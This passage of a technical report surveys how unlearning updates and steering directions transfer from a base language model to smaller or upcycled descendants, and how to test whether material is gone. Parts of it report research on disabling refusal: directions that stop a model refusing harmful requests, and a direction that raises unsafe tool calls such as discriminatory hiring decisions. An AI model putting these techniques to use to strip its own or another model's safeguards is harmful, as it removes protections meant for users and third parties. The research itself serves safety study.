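The paper prints the rule in step 4 in the wrong order, as T_out · τ · T_inᵀ, where τ is the task vector. If the base is 4,096 wide and the student 2,048, T_out is a 4096×2048 matrix, which cannot multiply a 4096×4096 update from the left. Transposing both sides of the second-to-last line of the paper's derivation gives the correct order, and Son and colleagues print the corresponding rule correctly. The misprinted rule would produce an error between models of different widths, but between models of the same width it would run and apply both rotations backwards.

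### An example with two and three activations

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs in the base but three of each in a wider descendant. The calibration set has one passage from the publisher's books and one ordinary sentence.

| Text | Enters the base's layer | Leaves the base's layer | Enters the descendant's layer | Leaves the descendant's layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's passage | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |
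| Ordinary sentence | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

C_in has the rows (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 1, 0). These already have length 1 and are perpendicular, so T_in equals C_in. In the same way, T_out has the rows (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0).

The update δ that makes the base forget the passage has the rows (−1, 0) and (0, 0), and cancels the base's first output. Multiplying δ by T_in gives the rows (−0.6, 0, −0.8) and (0, 0, 0). Multiplying this result by T_outᵀ from the left moves the non-zero row to third place, so δ_d has the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (−0.6, 0, −0.8).

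On the publisher's passage, the descendant's third output changes by −0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −1, which brings it to 0. The output on the ordinary sentence doesn't change. Padding δ with zeros to make it 3×3 would have put −1 in the top-left corner. The third output would have stayed at 1 on the passage, and the first would have wrongly fallen to −0.6.

### Students are usually narrower

The condition TTᵀ = I requires T to have one perpendicular row for every activation in the base. A space can't contain more perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so no such T exists when the descendant is narrower than the base. The formula in step 3 still returns a matrix, but that matrix projects the base's activations onto the directions the two models share best and drops the rest.

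Rinaldi and colleagues mention this projection. They also state that THESEUS preserves the overall size of an update, measured by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Their proof relies on the perpendicular rows, so it covers only descendants at least as wide as the base. The experiment in which they measured the norm also covers only such descendants.

Suppose the base has three inputs and the student has counterparts for only the first two. An update with the row (−0.6, 0, −0.8) has size 1 in the base, but only (−0.6, 0), with size 0.6, carries over to the student. If a passage produces the input (0.6, 0, 0.8) in the base and (0.6, 0) in the student, the update lowers the base's output by 1 and the student's by 0.36. If the student's weights have grown to compensate for the missing input, so that its output on the passage is 1 like the base's, the update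 lowers that output only to 0.64.

How much of δ is lost in a real student depends on which directions it acts on. If δ were spread evenly over all directions, halving the width on both sides would leave about half its size. An update concentrated on directions that both models share would lose much less.

### How much of a skill arrives

Rinaldi and colleagues tested THESEUS mainly on CLIP image models, which can sort images into named categories without special training but do it much better after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a source model on each of eight datasets, including satellite photos, traffic signs and handwritten digits, and moved the resulting task vectors to a target model. The table compares the average accuracy gain from these transferred vectors with the gain from fine-tuning the target directly.

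| Source and target | Target's accuracy before (%) | Gain with THESEUS (points) | Gain from fine-tuning (points) | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower to wider | 58.76 | 10.72 | 31.63 | 34% |
| Wider to narrower | 67.40 | 9.92 | 25.83 | 38% |
| Same architecture, different training data | 60.31 | 15.16 | 32.01 | 47% |
| Smaller to larger in both width and depth | 73.63 | 6.61 | 20.96 | 32% |

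Moving a random update through the fitted maps raised accuracy by no more than 0.37 points in the first setting, so the gains come from the task vector. The share of the possible gain that was achieved varied widely between datasets. The wider model gained about 20 points on handwritten digits but less than 10 of a possible 49 on traffic signs.

The second row is the closest to the case of a student, but its two models differ in width by only about a seventh (896 and 768). A student half as wide as its base would lose far more directions.

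The source and target models differ more in the experiments on T5, a family of language models. T5-3B and T5-Large have hidden states of the same width, but the feed-forward blocks of T5-3B are four times as wide inside. Rinaldi and colleagues fine-tuned T5-3B to judge whether one sentence follows from another and moved the encoder's update to T5-Large. They then trained a new linear classifier on the frozen encoder. With 100 batches of training examples, accuracy was 81.91% without the update and 85.84% with it, compared with 87.92% for a fully fine-tuned model. With 20 batches, the update raised accuracy from 57.87% to 79.91%.

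A new classifier can pick out and amplify a weak signal, which makes this test easy to pass. With T5-3B's own classifier instead, the corrected T5-Large reached 58.83%, far below the 91.09% of a fine-tuned model. T5-Large without the update scored 42.37%, but it used a randomly initialized classifier, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference the update caused.

The only test on generated text transferred a summarization update between two other T5 models. Overlap with the reference summaries rose from 0.105 to at most 0.144, about a fifth of the gain from fine-tuning, which reached 0.282.

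### Unaligned updates

These studies also measured transfer without alignment. When Rinaldi and colleagues padded the narrower model's task vector with zeros and added it to the wider model, average accuracy fell by 0.26 points. Between models of the same architecture, adding the task vector directly raised accuracy by only 0.28 points, so matching shapes alone helped very little.

Son and colleagues ran the same kinds of test and found that zero-filling lowered scores by 3.91 points and direct addition between models of the same architecture lowered them by 7.95. Cutting a wider model's task vector down to a narrower model's size, the same shortcut as keeping the first 2,048 rows and columns of δ, lowered accuracy from 62.19% to 44.72%.

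The scale s probably explains much of the disagreement. Son and colleagues added every update at full strength, while Rinaldi and colleagues tried several scales and reported the best result on labelled validation data. Even a harmful update does little damage when s is close to zero. A developer who chooses s by checking only that the descendant still works well would therefore select a scale so small that the descendant forgets nothing.

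Son and colleagues also found smaller gains for THESEUS than Rinaldi and colleagues had reported. Between the narrower and the wider model, they measured a gain of 3.81 points with 100 calibration images, compared with Rinaldi and colleagues' 5.83 points with 32. The search for the best scale may again partly explain the difference.

It is hard to say why THESEUS works as well as it does. Rinaldi and colleagues compare it with a simpler method that aligns inputs and outputs independently, and they attribute THESEUS's lead of about three points to aligning them jointly. But the formulas they give for the two methods are the same. The simpler method also changed the size of the update, which perpendicular rows would have prevented, so the code must differ from the description.

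### Matching layers and tokens

The maps only make sense if the developer pairs the right layers. For a target with twice as many layers, Rinaldi and colleagues inserted a new layer after each of the source's layers and gave it the average of its neighbours' weights. The source model's accuracy fell to 8.50%, but the update still produced the 6.61-point gain in the table. Son and colleagues paired each target layer with the source layer at the nearest relative depth.

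This rule discards updates when the student has fewer layers than its base. If the base has 32 layers and the student has 16, the student's first five layers correspond to the base's layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. If unlearning changed only layers 5, 6 and 7 of the base, the student would receive just the update to layer 6. The student may perform the computations of layers 5 and 7 elsewhere.

The two models' tokens must also be matched. The T5 models divide text in the same way, but a student with a different tokenizer may split a word into three pieces where the base uses two. Image models have a similar problem when they cut pictures into different numbers of patches. Rinaldi and colleagues compared ways of matching the patches, using one batch of images. Matching them by their position in the picture gave a gain of 5.90 points, while treating them as a plain sequence and stretching it to fit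 gave 0.83. A crude match between two tokenizers could likewise lose most of the update's benefit.

Structurally pruned models initially avoid the problem of finding partners, because the list of surviving units supplies the maps. These maps contain only zeros and ones, and the indexed update RδCᵀ from earlier is this special case of step 4. Once long training has made the list unreliable, a developer could fit the maps from activations instead. For upcycled models, each expert would need its own maps, fitted on the tokens the router sends to it. If a developer has replaced an attention layer with a recurrent one, there may be no matching layer to align.

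### Using gradients as well

THESEUS fits its maps without labels. Two related methods make an update more effective, or protect the target from it, by also using the target's gradients. Computing those gradients requires a loss, and therefore examples of the task.

For an input vector x and a gradient g at the layer's output (both written as rows), each step of gradient descent changes the weights by −η·gᵀx. The finished update is a sum of such products, so its columns correspond to input dimensions and its rows to dimensions of the output gradient. Son and colleagues' method, BiCo, therefore fits the input map on activations, as THESEUS does, but fits the output map on gradients. The formula is only approximate for most real updates because modern optimizers rescale each gradient.

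With 100 calibration images, BiCo raised the wider model's accuracy by 18.88 points, or 54% of the gain from fine-tuning. Moving the update from the wider model to the narrower one raised accuracy by 19.23 points, or 63% of the gain from fine-tuning. The paper reports a gain of 12.89 points for a target that was larger in both width and depth, but its baseline average is wrong. The eight baseline scores average 72.96%, not 70.29%, so the gain is 10.22 points. BiCo needs both the input and output maps. Between models of the same architecture, fitting only the input map gave 61.18% accuracy, below the 62.19% without any update, while fitting both gave 79.66%. BiCo can also fail badly with little data. With ten images, the narrower model's accuracy on satellite photos fell from 50.15% to 20.37%.

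*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) presents GradFix, which filters the update instead of rotating it. GradFix computes the target's gradient on a few labelled examples and keeps only the task vector entries whose signs match the direction that would reduce the target's loss. If the task vector is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and increasing each of the three weights would reduce the loss, GradFix adds a multiple of (0.3, 0, 0.1). For a small enough scale, such an update cannot increase the loss on those examples. The T5 experiment moved updates from one language model to another that was instruction-tuned. Average accuracy was 43.51% without an update (about the level of guessing), 42.12% after direct addition, 58.48% with GradFix and 89.40% after fine-tuning.

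GradFix requires both models to have the same architecture, so among the descendants it could suit an upcycled model's experts or the original layers of a depth-expanded model. It can remove harmful entries from the update but cannot move useful ones to the right positions. In the earlier network with swapped units, it would set the whole update to zero, which would prevent the damage but leave the model's knowledge of the books intact.

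Reordering the units is not enough either. TransFusion, an older method that looks for the best reordering, gained only 1.14 points in the THESEUS study and 1.55 in the BiCo study. Separately trained models evidently differ in much more than the order of their units.

When BiCo or GradFix is used for unlearning, the natural loss is the unlearning objective on the forget set. But anyone who has the forget set and can calculate the descendant's gradients can also rerun unlearning. In Son and colleagues' comparison with one example per class, accuracy was 64.12% after a single ordinary training step on the target, 71.09% with BiCo and 59.86% with THESEUS. A transported update may therefore achieve more than one training step, but unlearning normally takes dozens of steps.

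### Predicting a large model's gradients from a small one

Recover-to-Forget is the one method here that its developers designed for unlearning. It moves knowledge about gradients between models and doesn't use the base's δ. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recover-to-Forget*, wanted to avoid calculating a large model's full gradient for every deletion. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a smaller "proxy" model and 1,000 examples. For each example, calculate the proxy's full gradient and the gradient of a small LoRA add-on.
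2. Train a decoder, which is a separate neural network, to predict the full gradient from the add-on's gradient.
3. Write several paraphrases of the question that the large model should no longer answer. Calculate the add-on's gradients in the large model for all of them and take the average.
4. Use the decoder to turn this average into a full gradient, and change the large model's weights by one step.

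The decoder must fill in most of the full gradient from patterns it learned on the proxy. Let G be the full gradient for a 4096×4096 weight matrix, and let the add-on be the product AB of two thin matrices with rank 8. The add-on's gradients, GBᵀ and AᵀG, have 65,536 entries in total, while G has 16.8 million.

On the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge, a 7-billion-parameter model stopped giving the unwanted answer in 86.5% of cases after Recover-to-Forget and in 82.3% after a step along the true gradient. The model also kept more of its general ability with Recover-to-Forget. After fine-tuning on a few paraphrased forget examples, the score for recovered answers was 20.1 with Recover-to-Forget and 23.6 with the true gradient.

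Recover-to-Forget's reconstructed gradient worked better than the real one, which is odd. The method used five paraphrases, while the full-gradient baseline used only the target example, so the paraphrases may explain the difference. Averaging the full gradient over the same five paraphrases would have been a fairer comparison.

Liu and colleagues also bound the decoder's error on the large model by the sum of three terms: the decoder's error on the proxy, a measure of how different the two models' gradient distributions are, and the average distance between the two models' full gradients on the same examples. The second and third terms could be large for models from different families, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on how well the proxy matches the target. Computing the distance in the third term means subtracting one gradient from the other, so both must have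 the same number of entries. The gradients of a 3-billion-parameter proxy and a 7-billion-parameter target don't, and the description of the method doesn't explain how the decoder handles the difference.

The method is of little use for a phone model, because calculating its full gradient takes relatively little memory. It might suit an upcycled model much larger than its base, with the base as the proxy. However, the decoder would have no examples for the router, and the holder would still need to know what to delete.

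### A third of a deletion

The transport experiments on THESEUS, BiCo and GradFix described above all add a skill. Achieving a third of the possible gain is useful there, because it improves the target model with little effort from the developer. In unlearning, however, a deletion that is only a third complete can leave a passage fully intact in the model.

Suppose a student gives the next word of a memorized passage log-odds of 5 over all alternatives, a probability of 99.3%. The full deletion would lower the log-odds by 10, to −5, and the probability to 0.7%. If only a third of the change transfers, the log-odds fall to 1.67 and the probability to 84%. The word is still by far the most likely one, so a student that always outputs the most likely word would still reproduce the passage exactly. If the student instead sampled words according to their probabilities, the chance of producing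 50 such words in a row would fall from 71% to about 0.02%. A test based on random sampling could therefore suggest that the deletion succeeded even though always choosing the most likely word would reproduce the whole passage.

Tripling the scale is unlikely to supply the missing part, because it also triples the errors in the update. In the summarization experiment, a scale of 1 gave better results than 2, and at a scale of 4 the model performed worse than it did without the update.

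The comparison with added skills could also be too pessimistic, because learning to recognize traffic signs requires many weights to change together, while interrupting a memorized passage may take only one well-placed change. But a badly aligned update can also reduce recall by damaging the student, so a fall in recall only counts as forgetting if the student's results on the retain set hold up.

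A more modest use of a transported update is as a starting point for rerunning unlearning. In the THESEUS study, target models that started from the transported task vector got as far in 50 fine-tuning steps as others did in 150. If the same were true of unlearning, the holder would need a shorter run but would still need the forget set.

### Whether the calibration text must resemble the books

With THESEUS, a holder can avoid receiving the forget set only if the method works with other calibration text. Its formulas don't require the publisher's passages, but the fitted maps are reliable only for directions that the calibration text activates.

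In the example with two and three activations, suppose the developer calibrates on ordinary sentences alone. The first row of C_in is then (0, 0, 0), because the base's first input is never active. The method must still give T_in a first row of length 1 that is perpendicular to (0, 1, 0), but the data don't determine which one. If the row is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the deletion works perfectly. If it is (0.8, 0, −0.6), the update has no effect on the passage. If it is (−0.6, 0, −0.8), the update raises the output on the passage from 1 to 2.

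Real layers are rarely so clear-cut, and Son and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit shrinks gradually as the calibration images become less varied. When they drew all 100 images from a single class, BiCo raised average accuracy from 57.66% to 66.02%. Accuracy reached 70.31% with images from half of the classes and 76.54% with a random selection, so a single class gave almost half of the gain from a random selection. But even the single-class images came from the dataset for the skill in question, so the experiment doesn't show how well unrelated images would work.

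The required resemblance probably depends on the request. If the developer wants to remove a broad subject such as cybersecurity, ordinary technical writing might activate most of the relevant directions. For a publisher's novels, other fiction should cover the style and vocabulary, and reviews or plot summaries would add the characters' names. Verbatim memory is the hardest case, because some of the directions involved may become active only on the passages themselves. A developer with access to the descendant can check whether other text is similar enough by fitting the maps on it and measuring how well they predict the descendant's activations on the books. If the maps fit the books much worse than comparable novels, the developer has a reason not to trust the transported update.

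Sending δ instead of the books also carries a risk. Anyone who has both δ and the unlearned base can subtract δ from it to restore the original model, including what it learned from the books. This doesn't matter if the original weights are already public. If they aren't, the developer could keep both versions of the base private and send only δ and the activations it recorded on an agreed set of public texts. The holder would run the same texts through the descendant and fit the maps without having the base.

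## Transferring a direction in the hidden states

A developer can also transfer a direction in the base's hidden states, which is much smaller than a weight update. If the hidden states have 4,096 entries, the direction consists of just 4,096 numbers. Many concepts and behaviours correspond roughly to such a direction, and the more a text involves the concept, the further its hidden state lies in that direction. The developer finds the direction in the base, maps it into the descendant, and shifts the descendant's hidden states along it while the model runs, a technique called steering.

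### Finding and mapping a direction

Suppose the developer wants to suppress hazardous cybersecurity knowledge in a distilled student. The usual contrastive method works as follows:

1. Run hazardous questions and ordinary computing questions through the base. At one layer, record the hidden state for the last token of each question.
2. Subtract the average for the ordinary questions from the average for the hazardous ones. The result is the direction v.
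3. Run a set of calibration texts through both models and fit an affine map, h_d ≈ A·h_b + p, from the base's hidden states h_b to the student's h_d. Ridge regression finds the matrix A and the offset p that minimize the squared error plus a penalty, λ‖A‖², on large entries.
4. Convert the direction and scale it to length 1: r = Av / ‖Av‖.
5. Change the student's hidden state h at the matching layer for every token.

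There are three common ways to carry out step 5. Addition replaces h with h + αr, where a negative α moves the state away from the concept. Projection replaces it with h − (h·r)r, which removes the component along r. Clamping replaces it with h + (z − h·r)r, which sets that component to a chosen value z.

Step 4 doesn't use the offset p because a direction is a difference between two states, so p cancels: (Ah₁ + p) − (Ah₂ + p) = A(h₁ − h₂). *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) adds p to the converted direction anyway, but later studies leave it out.

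In a small example, the base model's hidden states average (3, 1) on hazardous questions and (1, 1) on ordinary ones, so v = (2, 0). The student has three activations, the rows of A are (0.6, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0), and p = (0, 1.5, 0). Then Av = (1.2, 0, 1.6) and r = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The table shows how each intervention changes the student's average states.

| Intervention | Hazardous question | Ordinary question |
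|---|---|---|
| None | (1.8, 2.5, 2.4) | (0.6, 2.5, 0.8) |
| Addition with α = −2 | (0.6, 2.5, 0.8) | (−0.6, 2.5, −0.8) |
| Projection | (0, 2.5, 0) | (0, 2.5, 0) |
| Clamping with z = 1 | (0.6, 2.5, 0.8) | (0.6, 2.5, 0.8) |

Addition pushes ordinary questions out of their usual range. Clamping to the ordinary level leaves them unchanged and makes the hazardous question's input to the later layers resemble an ordinary question's. Adding p to Av by mistake would give the direction (0.48, 0.6, 0.64), which also changes the second activation, although that activation doesn't distinguish the two kinds of question.

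Some descendants may not need a fitted map. *OPRD* (2026) argues that a shared origin matters more than a shared architecture. If a model has only been trained further, its hidden states stay closely aligned with the original's, while models that differ in depth, width or training history usually need a map between them. It is therefore reasonable to try v unchanged first on a lightly trained upcycled model or a model with unstructured pruning. For a model with structured pruning, the list of surviving units gives a first version of A. A student trained from random weights needs the full procedure.

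### Transfer between models of different sizes

Bello and colleagues fitted maps between the hidden states of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, using ten million tokens of general text for the base models and adding chat data for the instruction-tuned ones. They then used the maps to transfer a direction that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. The transferred direction worked about as well as the receiving model's own, whichever model it came from. However, they averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength.

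Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, got much less consistent results with the same pair of model sizes. They used 100 pairs of translated texts per language to compute directions that switch a model's answers from English to that language. They then clamped the receiving model's hidden states along the mapped direction and gave it 163 prompts that didn't ask for any particular language. The transferred direction worked about as well as the receiving model's own for some languages, but had almost no effect for others. It tended to work better for more common languages. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

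Chen and colleagues also ran text through the early layers of one model, then used the map to pass the hidden states to the later layers of the other. Going from the large model to the small one raised the loss 8.3% above the small model's, and going the other way raised it 39% above the large model's. This is mildly encouraging for distilled students, which are usually smaller than their base.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) fits the map on output embeddings, the vectors a model uses to score each possible next token, so it doesn't need to run calibration texts. Two models with the same tokenizer each have one such vector per token, so 100,000 tokens give 100,000 matching pairs. Directions for behaviours such as flattery and refusal transferred from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter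 model, and in most cases their effect followed a similar curve to that of the larger model's own direction. The method depends on the two models' embeddings being arranged similarly, which was true in the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families but much less so in Gemma 2.

A holder who must not see the forget set needs a map fitted without it. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested such a map in *PRISM*, on a direction for unsafe tool calls, such as one telling a recruitment program to reject applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They fitted the map only on harmless requests to use tools, then used it to move the direction from a smaller model to a larger one. The table gives the change in the rate of unsafe calls, in percentage points.

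| Models | Adding the transferred direction | Adding the larger model's own direction | Subtracting the transferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | +76.01 | +0.88 | Not tested |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | +3.62 | +7.38 | −7.65 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | +27.50 | +76.82 | −35.15 |

Subtraction is the closer analogy to unlearning. It worked in both models where Bonás and colleagues tried it, and no intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary tool use by more than 2.84 points. Bonás and colleagues chose the strength separately for each direction, so the first two columns are hard to compare.

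A control experiment raises more serious doubts. Random directions changed the rate of unsafe calls by at most 1.63 points in the larger models. But Bonás and colleagues also computed a direction after shuffling the labels that marked responses as safe or unsafe. Adding this direction to Llama 3.1 70B raised the rate by 46.50 points, more than the real transferred direction did. Part of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model along a direction common to all the test requests. The reduction in Llama also varied from 12.38 to 38.62 points, depending on which AI model judged the responses.

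Directions also transfer between model families, but less completely. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on neutral encyclopedia text. Transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment had 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that changed predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so a direction could not do better just by disturbing the model more.

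Sadeghi and Becker also transferred probes, which are directions for detecting a concept. In the base, a probe w gives a hidden state h_b the score w·h_b. If B maps the descendant's states back to the base's, the matching probe in the descendant is Bᵀw, because w·(Bh_d) = (Bᵀw)·h_d. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the receiving model's above-chance performance. A transferred direction is thus probably more reliable for detecting a concept in a descendant than for suppressing it.

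### Calibration text for the map

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) show in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* how strongly the result depends on the calibration text. They transferred a refusal direction between models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and measured its effect as a fraction of the effect of the receiving model's own direction.

| Text used to fit the map | Share of the effect (%) |
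|---|---|
| Maths problems only | 2 |
| Ordinary questions from nine subjects | 54 |
| The same questions, plus harmful and harmless requests from other collections | 88 |
| The same questions, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests of the original kind | 102 |

These experiments include a real pruned and distilled descendant, Llama 3.2 1B. A refusal direction from one of its teachers, Llama 3.1 70B, had 96% of the effect of the small model's own direction, but the map's training text included harmful requests. With only 16 requests of each kind, most of the weakest results were on this small model.

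The form of the calibration text matters as well as its subject. Armstrong and colleagues also transferred a direction that distinguishes right from wrong answers to science questions. Their general calibration set contained 600 questions from the same test, but this map reproduced only 16% of the possible gain. The direction came from questions followed by an answer, while the calibration set contained those questions without answers. Similarly, questions about the plots of the publisher's books would probably be poor calibration text for a direction found in passages of prose.

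Armstrong and colleagues propose a score for checking the calibration text in advance. Let X contain the base's hidden states on these texts, one per row, after subtracting their average. With v as a column, the score is

c = ‖Sv‖ / ‖v‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

In the simplest case, v points along one of the main axes of variation in X. If a is the sum of the squared values along that axis, then c = a / (a + λ). With λ = 1, a = 19 gives c = 0.95 and a = 1 gives c = 0.5. Refusal experiments with a score of at least 0.95 reproduced 99% of the effect on average, while those with a score below 0.8 reproduced only 4%.

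This score is useful when the forget set is confidential, because v and X both come from the base. The holder only needs to send back the value of λ from the fit. A high score shows that the calibration text covers the direction, but the two models may still represent the concept differently.

A holder who can see suitable examples has little reason to transfer a refusal direction, because directions computed in the receiving model from the same 32 requests achieved 97% of the full effect. Transfer is most useful when the holder cannot receive the forget set but can fit a map on public text of the same kind.

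### Broad subjects and single books

A direction is an average over many texts, so it suits subjects and behaviours that many texts share. Cybersecurity questions differ in wording and detail, but these differences largely cancel out in the average. One person's record provides little to average, so the difference between it and ordinary text reflects its length, style and subject as well as the name in it. Suppressing a direction computed from that difference would affect many harmless texts.

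Several books by one author provide more text, but this method is still poorly suited to memorized wording. To continue a 200-token passage exactly, a model must predict the right token 200 times, and those predictions may depend on many directions. One direction might represent the author's style or fictional world. Suppressing that direction could disrupt the passage, but it could also affect reviews, imitations and other novels that the model should still handle.

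Names and places may also transfer unpredictably. Chen and colleagues found that features of sentence structure in GPT-2 models transferred fairly consistently, while features of meaning tended to transfer either well or hardly at all.

Steering a model toward "I don't know" doesn't avoid these problems. When Sadeghi and Becker tried this on factual questions, the share that the models declined to answer rose by 18 to 44 percentage points among questions they had previously answered wrongly and with uncertainty, but by only 1 to 7 points among those they had answered correctly. Models usually predict memorized passages with confidence, so moderate steering of this kind would probably have little effect on those passages.

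The damage can also add up as more requests arrive. Removing a separate direction from a 2,048-entry hidden state for each of 100 requests takes away almost 5% of its dimensions. This accumulation is less of a problem for a developer who wants to remove one subject than for one who handles frequent requests about individual books.

### From run-time suppression to the weights

Steering normally happens in the program that runs the model and leaves the weights unchanged. *CRISP* (2025) points out that the knowledge therefore remains intact, which limits the method when developers release the weights. Anyone with the phone model's weights could run them without steering. Users of a hosted model cannot turn steering off, although prompts that avoid the chosen direction may still elicit the knowledge.

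Projection can also go into the weights themselves. Each attention or feed-forward block multiplies its internal activations by an output matrix W and adds the result to the hidden state. The developer replaces W with

W* = (I − rrᵀ)W

in every block, and applies the same projection to any output biases and to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start. No part of the model can then write anything along r, so h·r is always 0. For example, with r = (0.6, 0, 0.8), a column (1, 0, 1) of W becomes (0.16, 0, −0.12), whose component along r is 0. This calculation assumes that blocks add their outputs directly to the hidden state. Some architectures rescale them first, and the projection then has to account for that.

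The projection's effect on a descendant depends on how the developer made it. In an upcycled model, applying the projection to every expert's output matrix removes the component along r whichever experts the router selects and whatever their gate values, because a weighted sum of vectors with no component along r also has none. In a model with unstructured pruning, the projection can turn zeros into non-zero weights. Applying the pruning mask again restores the zeros but may also bring back part of the component along r.

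A single direction may not fit every layer. When Armstrong and colleagues removed one refusal direction from all layers, the models still refused 19% of harmful requests. Removing a separate direction at each layer reduced this to 8 or 9%. But separate directions are harder to write into the weights, because each hidden state also carries the outputs of earlier blocks. Removing a direction can also damage a model. Removing Gemma 2 27B's own refusal direction made all its answers repetitive.

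Even a perfect projection erases only what the model encodes along r. Suppose two activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for hazardous questions and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for ordinary ones, with each pair equally common. Both kinds of question average (0, 0), so the contrastive method finds no direction. But multiplying the two activations gives 1 for every hazardous question and −1 for every ordinary one, and later layers can compute something similar. Methods that erase several directions at once can block all linear classifiers, but they don't necessarily prevent this kind of calculation.

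The units that produce the signal along the erased direction also survive, as do the later layers that respond to it. The original output matrix is W = W* + r(rᵀW), and the projection removes only the second term. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, the missing information is a list of 8,192 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the whole matrix. A rank-1 LoRA add-on, the smallest possible, could restore it exactly. Fine-tuning would still have to find suitable values, but the edited model may relearn easily, like the patched student in the two-unit network.

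CRISP also describes an earlier method, PISCES, that changes the weights more selectively. PISCES edits selected features in the feed-forward weights using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal signals into many features. The developer still has to find all the features that matter.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a study that transfers an unlearning direction from a base model to a distilled, pruned or upcycled descendant and then tests whether the material is gone. The Llama result comes closest for a pruned and distilled model, but it concerns refusal. The closest result for mixture-of-experts models is in *VERS* (2026), which moved a direction that shortens reasoning from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to larger ones with up to 235 billion parameters. The direction worked at every size tested, with its strength tuned for each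 model. The largest model is a mixture of experts, but the experiment did not test unlearning, and none of the larger models is known to have been upcycled from the source model.

The small Korean and English models that Lee, Foote and colleagues used to study relearning would be a practical starting point:

1. Train a base on both languages and make a distilled, a pruned and an upcycled descendant from it. Repeat every step with a base trained only on English, to get an oracle for each descendant.
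2. Unlearn Korean in the first base. Calculate one direction from the contrast between Korean and English text in the original base, and another from the average change that unlearning caused in the hidden states for Korean text. Use an objective other than RMU, whose random target would largely determine the second direction.
3. Map both directions into each descendant. Fit one map on English text, another on Korean text from outside the forget set, and a third on the forget set itself.
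4. Apply each direction at run time and then in the weights. Compare the results with those of random directions, directions from shuffled labels and the descendant's own direction, all at the same cost to English.
5. Fine-tune the models with edited weights on Korean, and compare how fast they relearn it with the oracles and with descendants on which unlearning was rerun.

If the maps fitted only on English worked, holders would not need any text of the kind being forgotten. If Korean returned much faster after the edit than it did in the oracles, the edit would only have suppressed it. Adding a few invented books to the original training data would extend the experiment to the publisher's case.

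## Testing the descendants and comparing the cost of the routes

Whichever route the developer takes, the phone model needs its own tests. The base model's results don't reliably predict the phone model's, because an update may only partly carry over to a descendant, and the student models in Dankers and Raunak's study had memorized text that their teachers had not. The tests should also cover the version that users receive, since phone models usually store their weights at reduced precision. Xiao, Xu and colleagues mention that this compression might restore unlearned knowledge, but they did not test this.

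A sensible order runs from cheap tests to expensive ones:

1. Before unlearning, measure how much of the forget set the descendant can reproduce and how many questions about it the descendant can answer.
2. After unlearning, repeat the test of verbatim recall.
3. Repeat the questions, with some in new wordings.
4. Run a membership inference test, which tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text.
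5. Measure general ability and the skills that this descendant is for.
6. Fine-tune a copy on forget-type data and measure how fast the material returns.

The first measurement needs a large sample if memorized passages are rare. In Borkar and colleagues' experiment, the distilled student memorized 0.07% of the texts. At that rate, a test on 1,000 texts has about an even chance of finding no memorized ones. If the model reproduces none of 3,000 randomly chosen passages, the true rate is probably below 0.1%.

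### Verbatim recall

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, provide a benchmark close to the publisher's case. It tests the removal of the Harry Potter books and of BBC news articles from models with 7 billion parameters. For verbatim recall, the model receives the opening of each passage, and a measure called ROUGE-L compares its continuation with the real one:

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps, and m and n are the lengths of the two texts. The benchmark averages this score over the forget set.

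An average can hide verbatim copying, the thing a publisher cares about most. If the model reproduces one passage in 100 word for word, the average barely changes. The developer should therefore also count exact matches and look at the worst cases. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports a useful measure for this called extraction strength, which is the share of a text, counted from the end, that the model completes exactly when it always picks the most likely token. A model that needs the first 120 tokens of a 200-token passage to complete the other 80 scores 0.4.

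After unlearning, a model can also still produce a passage when given an unusual prompt. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, recommend the adversarial compression ratio for such cases. This is the length of the passage divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If the shortest prompt for a 50-token passage is 10 tokens, the ratio is 5, and most of the passage must have come from the model. They cite earlier work in which the ratio for Harry Potter text did not change after an attempt to unlearn the books.

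### Knowledge questions

MUSE also applies ROUGE-L to answers about the forget set, where the metric is much less suitable. If the reference answer is "She was born in Lisbon", then "Lisbon is her birthplace" is also correct but scores only 0.22 because it shares one word with the reference, while the wrong answer "She was born in Madrid" scores 0.8. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) criticizes ROUGE-L for this reason and uses another language model to judge whether each answer is correct. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found models that scored well on forgetting but still gave the sensitive information in other words. An AI judge also makes mistakes, so someone should check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

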